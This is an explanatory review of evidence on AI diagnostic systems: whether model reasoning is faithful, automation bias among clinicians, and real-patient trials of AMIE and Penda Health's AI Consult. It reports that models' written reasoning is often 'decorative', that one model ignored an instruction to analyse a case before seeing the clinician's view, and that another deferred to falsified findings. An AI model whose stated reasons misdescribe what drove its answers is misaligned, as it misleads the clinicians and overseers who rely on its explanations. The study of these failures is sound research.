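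An explanation can be accurate even if removing one of the findings it cites would not change the diagnosis, because many diagnoses have more evidence than necessary. If a patient has crushing chest pain, an ECG typical of a heart attack and a blood test showing heart damage, removing any one of these should leave the diagnosis unchanged. A physician who cited all three would still be describing her reasoning honestly.

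Bolla and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that removing a concept changed correct answers less often (21%) than incorrect ones (40%). Spare evidence could explain part of this difference, since easy cases have more of it and so losing one concept matters less. Chance could explain another part, because the models sometimes changed their answers even when the question stayed the same. The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of an explanation is true.

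Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the passages that the models had quoted from each question, one at a time. Only about 10% of these replacements changed the answer. They also report that a replacement was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. But only 8 to 14 of each model's 100 answers were wrong at the start, so there were many more right answers to spoil, and average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

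Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, avoided some of these problems by checking the reasoning text as well as the answer. They edited questions by changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A model could therefore be right to keep its answer, but its reasoning should still have accounted for the new fact.

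In 72.9% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change to the question. For example, one question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still discussed the acute form and gave the same drug. The 72.9% figure comes from a word search, which could miss cases where a model took the change into account without repeating the word, but the figure was similar, at 74.3%, when a second language model judged meaning instead.

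Xu and colleagues also damaged the reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step or replacing a key word, and then let the model continue. Typical accuracy did not change, and the models generally did no worse when they answered without writing any reasoning. The researchers call such text "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful text, which misdescribes what drove the answer, and note that decorative text may still help a reader check the answer.

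The 72.9% comes from 11 small open models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. All three studies used exam questions, many of which a model can probably answer by recognition alone. Written reasoning should matter more in a system like MAI-DxO, because the text the model uses to choose the next test includes the current list of diseases. Some models improved greatly inside MAI-DxO, which would be hard to explain if the writing had no effect. Even so, the debate could influence the choice of a test even if the stated reason for that test is not the true one, and none of the three studies examined this. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning.

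### What a log can establish

A log of what a system did is more dependable than its explanation of why it did it. INTERNIST-I displayed its ranked diseases as it worked. Software around a language model can save the same information, along with every request and result and their times. The table applies this to the man with chest pain, again supposing that he has a torn aorta.

| Question | What the log can establish |
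|---|---|
| Did the program consider a torn aorta? | Whether it named the disease, and when |
| Did it look for evidence of one? | Whether it requested the second blood pressure reading or the scan |
| Did it have the uneven pressure when it committed to a diagnosis? | Whether the result arrived before the diagnosis |
| Did the uneven pressure cause the new ranking? | Only that the ranking changed after the result arrived |

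The first three answers hold even if none of the written reasoning influenced the diagnosis. If the program never named a torn aorta, nobody could have acted on it, so it matters little whether its calculations contained some trace of the disease. A reader can also use the log to tell whether the program never requested the second reading or received it and diagnosed a heart attack anyway, which can't be determined from the final answer alone.

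The surrounding software has to keep this log, because a model's own summary may be wrong. In the cases that Hsu and colleagues examined, MedGemma lost track of tests it had already ordered. An investigator could answer the fourth question by rerunning the saved case with equal blood pressures in both arms. This requires the same version of the model and several repetitions, since small changes in wording can also alter an answer. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer to the newborn question after one of three rewordings meant to preserve the facts. The rubric paper adds that a changed answer does not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful.

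Logs can also show whether a debate between roles was a real exchange. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, used a language model to audit 14,400 cases from six systems in which several simulated specialists discuss a patient. In 98.4% of cases, the specialists repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.8%, the final answer gave too much weight to one role's authority, and in 5.1%, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority. In that last group, a physician who saw only the agreed answer would not know that some of the specialists had been right.

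These rates are approximate, because medical experts who checked a sample of the auditor's work rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged. The experts could make that check only because the logs preserved the whole discussion, including the disagreement that a summary of the consensus would have left out.

### Do explanations help clinicians notice errors?

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped clinicians notice wrong advice, but the evidence for this is discouraging. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians diagnosed vignettes with help from an AI model. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: systematically biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and adding image explanations did not remove the harm. An image can mark where a program found its evidence, but the clinician still has to judge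 whether the program interpreted that evidence correctly.

Written explanations may be more persuasive. Bokov and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Agreement is dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong, so a developer cannot take an increase in it as a sign that the explanations work.

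In a later study, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that people without medical training cannot judge an answer by how well it reads. The study also measured opinions of the replies, not whether anyone caught an error. Neither of the two 2023 studies tested the strongest current models, whose explanations could be more accurate, more persuasive or both.

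### Validation or explanation?

Some researchers doubt that explanations can make medical AI safe. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam on older explanation methods, which show the features that most influenced a prediction. These displays can make a program seem to reason like a person when it is relying on a crude shortcut, and so lead to misplaced trust.

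If so, it matters more to validate the system by measuring how often it is right in patients like those it will serve. Physicians already rely on blood tests whose chemistry they could not explain, because someone has measured the tests' error rates. A hospital choosing between a system that is right 90% of the time with no explanation and one that is right 80% of the time with an eloquent explanation should normally choose the first, since the experiments above give no evidence that eloquence would make up for the lower accuracy.

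A physician treats one patient at a time. Suppose a program is right in 95% of patients with chest pain, but in this case it has read another patient's ECG. The physician can't discover the mistake from the 95% figure, but she might from a list of the findings behind the diagnosis. She needs some basis for contesting the answer, and some regulators also require one that she can review. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a consultant surgeon worried that a junior doctor may not feel able to question a confident but wrong answer from an AI system.

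Both arguments are right, but about different decisions. Validation should settle whether a hospital uses the system, and no explanation can replace it. Validation is not enough to contest a single diagnosis, but a physician can do that without a complete account of the model's calculations. She can check whether each cited finding is in the record, as the software built by Feng and colleagues does automatically, and whether the findings favour the diagnosis over competing diagnoses. She can also look for a dangerous disease that nobody has tested for. If the program attributes the uneven blood pressure to the cuff, she can measure it again, whether or not that was the true reason for the program's answer.

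Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the system. If a referral letter caused a wrong diagnosis but the system gave a different reason, correcting that reason will not prevent the next error. To find the cause, the maintainers would have to run the case again without the letter.

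## Do clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

Hospitals usually expect clinicians to check a diagnostic system's advice before acting on it. In experiments, clinicians caught some errors but accepted many others, even after training in the limits of AI, and some gave up their own correct diagnoses.

Suppose a program diagnoses a heart attack in the man with chest pain, who actually has a torn aorta. To catch the mistake, the physician needs time to review the case and access to the findings, including the blood pressure in both arms. She also has to know that a torn aorta can look like a heart attack, and she needs a reason to doubt the program, which she may not have if it was right about her last 50 patients. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that relying on human oversight means assuming reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true.

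Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

### GPT-4 scored higher without the physicians

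*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on six written cases in late 2023. The cases came from the 105 that Eta Berner and her colleagues had used to compare diagnostic programs in 1994. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The physicians earned points for naming plausible diseases, listing the findings for and against each, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing next steps.

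The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points (−4 to 8) was consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These scores include credit for a thorough written list of evidence, although some news reports, including HealthDay's *Doctors don't do better at diagnosing health problems with AI assistance* (2024), presented them as the share of correct diagnoses. A language model produces such a list easily, but a physician with an hour for six cases may not. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once. The trial is good evidence that access to a capable model doesn't by itself make physicians better at diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much better the model was at finding the right disease.

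A later trial gave 92 physicians five cases on managing a patient's care. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

### Whose opinion should come first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the same six cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model could then write a comparison showing where they agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and 43 wrote down their own first.

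| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Clinician's opinion first, then the AI's | 82% |
| AI's opinion first, then the clinician's | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it later. The 43 clinicians who saw it later rose from 75% on their first answers to 82% afterward, though part of that rise may come from looking at the case again. After seeing the AI's opinion, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

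The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, but it apparently did not. When the model worked from the case alone, 3% of its lists of diseases included all three diagnoses that the clinician had made without AI, compared with 48% when it had already received those diagnoses. As with the referral letter in the earlier example, the model may be repeating the physician's opinion instead of giving an independent one.

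*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered questions about 13 medical images and then received a false finding about each. It switched to the wrong answer in ten cases when the text attributed the finding to a radiologist, but in only one when a software tool returned it. The two messages also differed in form, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the whole difference.

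### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that planted errors in the model's advice, which neither Goh nor Everett and their colleagues did. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the others could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

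Physicians given the unaltered advice had an average reasoning score of 84.9%, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For physicians given the partly wrong advice, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the other cases, where physicians given wrong advice were right only about 62% of the time.

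The trial had no group working without AI. Some of the physicians would probably have missed these diagnoses on their own, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that level.

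Radiologists can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

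Less experienced physicians may gain the most from a system's correct advice, but they are also the least able to notice its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved diagnosis by less experienced physicians but not by specialists. A hospital that gives such a system to the physicians it would help most may therefore supervise it less effectively.

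In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Their accuracy improved on average with the AI, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice from the AI. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

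Real systems are usually wrong less often than the ones in these experiments, so the experiments may exaggerate the total harm. But a lower error rate gives clinicians less reason to doubt the system, so each remaining error may be harder to catch.

### Average accuracy can hide missed errors

Clinicians' average accuracy can rise with the system's help even while their accuracy falls on the cases the system gets wrong. The table shows this with invented numbers for 1,000 patients, of whom the system diagnoses 900 correctly.

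| | Patients | Clinicians right alone | Clinicians right with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 900 | 675 (75%) | 828 (92%) |
| System wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 735 (73.5%) | 858 (85.8%) |

Overall, clinicians are right about 12 percentage points more often with the system, but when the system is wrong, they are right only half as often as they would be alone. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the system's errors needs to know the figure in the second row, which is missing from trials that report only the average.

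A higher average does not guarantee that patients benefit. Here the system's correct advice adds 153 correct diagnoses and its wrong advice removes 30. Suppose each of the 153 spares a patient 1 unit of harm, but each of the 30 is a missed torn aorta that causes 10 units. The advice would then prevent 153 units of harm and cause 300.

A low overall rate of harm can also reflect the system's accuracy more than clinicians' ability to catch its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists reached harmful conclusions by adopting an AI's error in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those readings, so one in ten of its errors led to a harmful conclusion. That proportion is still much lower than in the trials with planted errors.

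### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reported both effects for CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer and sources, and could then change their own answer.

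The physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 of the decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in only 31 of these (65%).

Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one of CORA's sources supported its answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Corrected a wrong answer when CORA was right | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong |
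|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. The physicians also did not accept all of CORA's answers. Judging an answer by whether its sources seemed to support it usually helped them, but it also led them to abandon right answers. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers would appear to have support, and physicians who already found CORA convincing may have been readier to see support in its sources. The citations may therefore have caused less of the difference than it appears from the table.

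### The question nobody asked

Another difficulty is that a system that chooses questions and tests also determines what evidence the clinician sees. Suppose it never requests the man's blood pressure in both arms. The physician then reviews a record of chest pain, sweating and smoking, with a diagnosis of heart attack that nothing in the record contradicts.

In the earlier calculation for this patient, a torn aorta became the leading diagnosis only after the second reading. A physician who reasons correctly from a record without that reading will therefore agree that a heart attack is more likely. To catch the error, she has to notice that a measurement is missing, which is harder than noticing that a conclusion doesn't fit the findings.

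Omissions were also the most common serious error in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a large test of AI advice. Its cases came from physicians' real requests for a specialist's opinion, and specialists judged which tests, treatments and other actions were appropriate in each. More than 80% of the systems' potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

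No trial seems to have directly tested whether clinicians notice when a system fails to ask a question. The experiments described so far gave clinicians findings that someone else had already collected. Everett and colleagues acknowledge in a 2025 version of their study that they took the collection of findings for granted.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes closest to testing whether clinicians catch the system's mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In some of them, an assistant listened, displayed possible diseases, and suggested questions and examinations. The physicians' final list of up to three diseases included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least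 one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When physicians couldn't see the suggestions, the figure was still 38.8%, because some cases led both the physician and the software to the same wrong diagnosis. The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. The physicians also led the conversation and could ask any question, unlike a physician who receives a finished interview.

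Researchers could test whether clinicians notice when the system fails to ask an important question. They could have the system interview simulated patients, then delete one question that helps distinguish between diagnoses, along with its answer, from half of the records. The share of clinicians who asked the missing question would show how often they catch such omissions.

### Do clinicians lose the skills they need for checking?

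Years of reliance on a system could make physicians worse at checking it. If recognition comes with practice, as Croskerry argues, a student who always sees the system's answer first may never develop it, and an experienced physician may lose it. A very accurate system would also give both few chances to practise catching errors.

There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians catch the mistakes language models make in diagnosis. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warnings about this to opinion papers and surveys. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses two studies of learners. One followed their AI use and critical thinking over time, but both were self-reported. The other was a randomised trial that tested whether plausible errors from a language model would mislead 111 students. It measured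 the immediate effect, not the effect of months of use.

A better study would measure how accurately clinicians diagnose without the system, both before and after several months of using it, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. A hospital could collect some of this evidence by withholding the system's advice on a small random sample of low-risk cases and tracking how clinicians' accuracy on those cases changed.

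### What might help

A common suggestion is for clinicians to record their own opinion before seeing the system's, and some already do. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainees in German general practice, quotes one as saying, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

Clinicians who record their own answer before seeing the system's may still fail to catch its mistakes. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded an answer first, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who went first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first, although the trial was not designed to test resistance to wrong advice.

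Having physicians record their opinion first is still worthwhile, because otherwise a hospital can't tell whether a physician caught an error, accepted one or would have made the same mistake alone. The software should also withhold the physician's opinion from the model until the model has given its own, because the model may otherwise repeat what the physician said.

Training alone seems to do little to help clinicians catch the system's mistakes. Twenty hours of it did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, and Sherbino's lessons on bias did not reduce errors among medical students. Attaching a warning to each recommendation has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of them also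 saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (range 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the difference. The traffic light may also work better on errors planted by researchers than on natural ones. Other models can often detect a planted error, but if they all have the same gap in knowledge, they may rate a wrong diagnosis green, which would give the physician even less reason to doubt it.

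To help catch questions the system failed to ask, a display could list the dangerous diseases that nobody has yet tested for, and the physician could question and examine the patient herself. This takes time that hospitals often hope to save by using the system.

### Should the system act alone on some tasks?

Supervision might make a system less accurate if clinicians reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. In the invented table, the system alone would diagnose 900 patients correctly, while clinicians using it would diagnose 858 correctly, because they catch 30 of its errors but override its correct advice 72 times.

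Several studies have found that physicians using AI can do worse than AI working alone. In the latest version of their study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians access to GPT-5.4. It improved their recommendations, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared treatment plans by 250 physicians with those of an AI system. On the same cases, the system's plans scored 19 points higher than those of physicians using it. A review of many such studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone. On this evidence, a compulsory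 human check could take up time, reduce accuracy and give patients false reassurance.

These systems mostly worked from cases that people had already prepared. Goh and colleagues say their results do not justify diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because the test did not include interviewing a patient or collecting data. The scoring in the lung cancer study may also favour software, because it measured how fully a written plan met a panel's requirements, and a physician may leave out of the plan a step that she would take in practice.

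Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that physicians and AI could do better together than either does alone. If the physicians had included the useful recommendations they left out, the combined answers would have outscored both the physicians and the AI. Some systems are not safe enough to act alone, because following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

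These replies are convincing for diagnosis as a whole, but less so for small steps within it. A system could reasonably request a second blood pressure reading or a cheap blood test without waiting for approval, because an unnecessary test of this kind does little harm and the result gives the physician more to check. Letting the system decide alone that a patient does not need a scan for a torn aorta is much riskier, because if it is wrong, no one will have a scan result that could reveal the mistake.

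## What has happened when real patients were involved?

Most of the results so far come from written cases, actors or old records. A few studies have used an AI system in the care of real patients. Only one of them, a randomised trial in Kenya, was designed mainly to find out whether the patients did better, and it found no clear difference.

### AMIE before urgent appointments

Google's AMIE, which had earlier questioned patient actors by text chat, interviewed real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. A preprint by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, described the study in March. *The Lancet* published it on October 8, according to Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026). (Brodeur also led the earlier study in which o1-preview read emergency records.)

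The participants were adults who were already patients at the clinic, spoke English as their main language and had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem. Clinic staff had ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and appointments about mental health complaints. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because a physician had to watch their screen.

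Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the illness and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the physician, who received a transcript and a summary. A second physician watched the whole chat live and had to stop it if anyone was at risk of harm, the patient became very distressed, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked. Afterwards, the supervising physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

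The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of these patients, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 then saw their physician. Two of the 14 who did not finish had to leave because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, which the clinic's records had not shown. A system in ordinary use would have to handle such patients. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

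The supervisors did not stop any of the chats. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, they flagged one invented statement and added clinical clarifications in five cases. The preprint counts only three such remarks and describes each. One supervisor corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future, another asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, and a third clarified when a patient should seek emergency care. The last two cases are more worrying than the wrong date, because such questions and warnings protect patients whose illness turns out to be dangerous.

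### What 98 chats without a safety stop can show

Suppose each chat has the same probability p of needing a safety stop. The chance that none of n chats needs one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 98 patients, the bound is about 3%, so the system could need stopping in up to 300 of every 10,000 chats. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of no stops in a study of this size. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 chats without a stop, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000.

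Even the 3% applies only to patients like these, and only to the rate of stopped chats. A supervisor can stop a chat only after noticing a danger, so a disease that both AMIE and the supervisor missed would not be counted. No patient in the study was sent to emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises someone who needs it. Brodeur and colleagues also note that patients knew a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online.

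A reasonable answer can still cause harm. One physician rated a chat as somewhat harmful because AMIE had listed lymphoma as a possibility and the patient seemed more anxious afterwards. A longer list of diseases is more likely to include the right one, but it will also frighten more people who turn out to have something minor.

### How good were AMIE's diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's ranked list reviewed the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether the list included that diagnosis or a very close one.

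| Position of the final diagnosis | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the top three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the top seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

Some news reports led with the 90%, but a list of seven diseases leaves the physician with much of the work still to do.

The final diagnosis was also not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The treating physician may already have read AMIE's list. AMIE did slightly better on these patients than on the 46 with a test-confirmed diagnosis, which could reflect its influence on the final diagnosis, easier illnesses or chance.

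Eight physicians also compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its plans with those of the treating physicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the treating physicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The treating physicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and see the transcript of AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only the chat.

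Hiding the source of each plan worked only partly. The evaluators guessed the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, compared with the 42% expected from random guessing. Any opinions they held about AI could therefore have affected some ratings.

In an exploratory analysis, AMIE's confidence rose and its uncertainty fell during the chats by a similar amount whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. Neither its confidence nor the entropy of its list of diagnoses was associated with accuracy. A stopping rule, as discussed earlier, that ended the interview at a set level of confidence would therefore have been little help in telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. When AMIE succeeded, it was usually on the right track from the first exchange.

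Physicians completed a survey after 60 of the 98 visits and had read AMIE's report before 44 of them. They said it helped them prepare for 33 of those visits and might have changed what they did in 25. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any changes were improvements.

### An AI interview before virtual visits

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, was already using an AI interview routinely. Patients in its virtual urgent care service answered the software's questions by chat, and if its confidence was high enough, the software gave the physician a diagnosis and a plan. Brodeur and colleagues describe the software as a group of machine-learning models combined with rules, so it worked quite differently from AMIE.

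Dan Zeltzer and colleagues looked back at 461 of these visits from the summer of 2024. The software's initial recommendations agreed with the physician's final ones in 57% of visits. Physician reviewers rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67%. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software, and the study left out visits in which the software's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation.

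The researchers also did not know whether the treating physicians had read the software's advice, which makes both results hard to interpret. If the physicians had read it, they may have agreed with the software partly because of its advice. If they had not, the agreement is independent support for the software, and showing them the advice might have improved their decisions. Where a physician and the software disagreed, the physician may have rejected the advice, with or without good reason, or never opened it. Software can easily record whether a physician has opened a recommendation, so future studies should report this.

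### A check on clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, mostly in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they type. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if the clinician may want to look at something, and a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

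AI Consult checks the work of a clinician, who questions the patient, orders the tests and makes the diagnosis. The software can point out a step the clinician has missed. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one such case. A clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The software displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

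Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 15 clinics from January to April 2025 in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians in each clinic to use AI Consult. The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians judged a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had used the software.

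Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers calculate that these clinicians avoided a diagnostic error in one of every 18 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 35% to 29%. The same calculation implies that the share with a treatment error fell from about 55% to 48%.

The physicians could judge only what the clinician had written down. An alert about a missing detail might lead a clinician to examine the patient properly or just to write a fuller note, and either would look like better care. The largest fall, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where this problem is probably greatest. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physician panel and took part in the analysis. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did, with 19% fewer diagnostic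 errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. This is a reason to be cautious about studies graded only by a language model.

In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who could not. The benefit grew after Penda appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with that of others. Over the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from it, which would be the opposite of the loss of skill that some researchers fear. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

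The study's one measure of patients' health came from follow-up calls, which fewer than four in ten patients answered. In these calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers found no case in which the software's advice caused harm, but iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study and that following the AI's alerts might have prevented both deaths.

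### Did the patients recover better?

A larger group of researchers then ran a trial at Penda to find out. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that it assigned clinicians, each with a cluster of patients, rather than individual patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

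The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not gone away. Experts decided which cases counted.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

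The adjusted estimate favours the software even though the AI group had slightly more failures. This can happen because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the unadjusted totals can mislead. In 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimate favoured the software. The adjusted comparison is fairer, but news reports of a "23% decrease" should also have given the two totals.

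As in the first study, the clinicians' decisions did seem to improve. Kenyan family physicians who reviewed notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI Consult. The use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not clearly improve. The language model cost about four cents per patient.

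Better decisions may have made little difference to recovery because most patients would have recovered anyway. In the first study, physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors that physicians count therefore probably do no harm within two weeks. A clinician who treats a cough correctly but overlooks anaemia has made a diagnostic error, but the patient will still report feeling better. Undiagnosed high blood pressure may do no noticeable harm for years.

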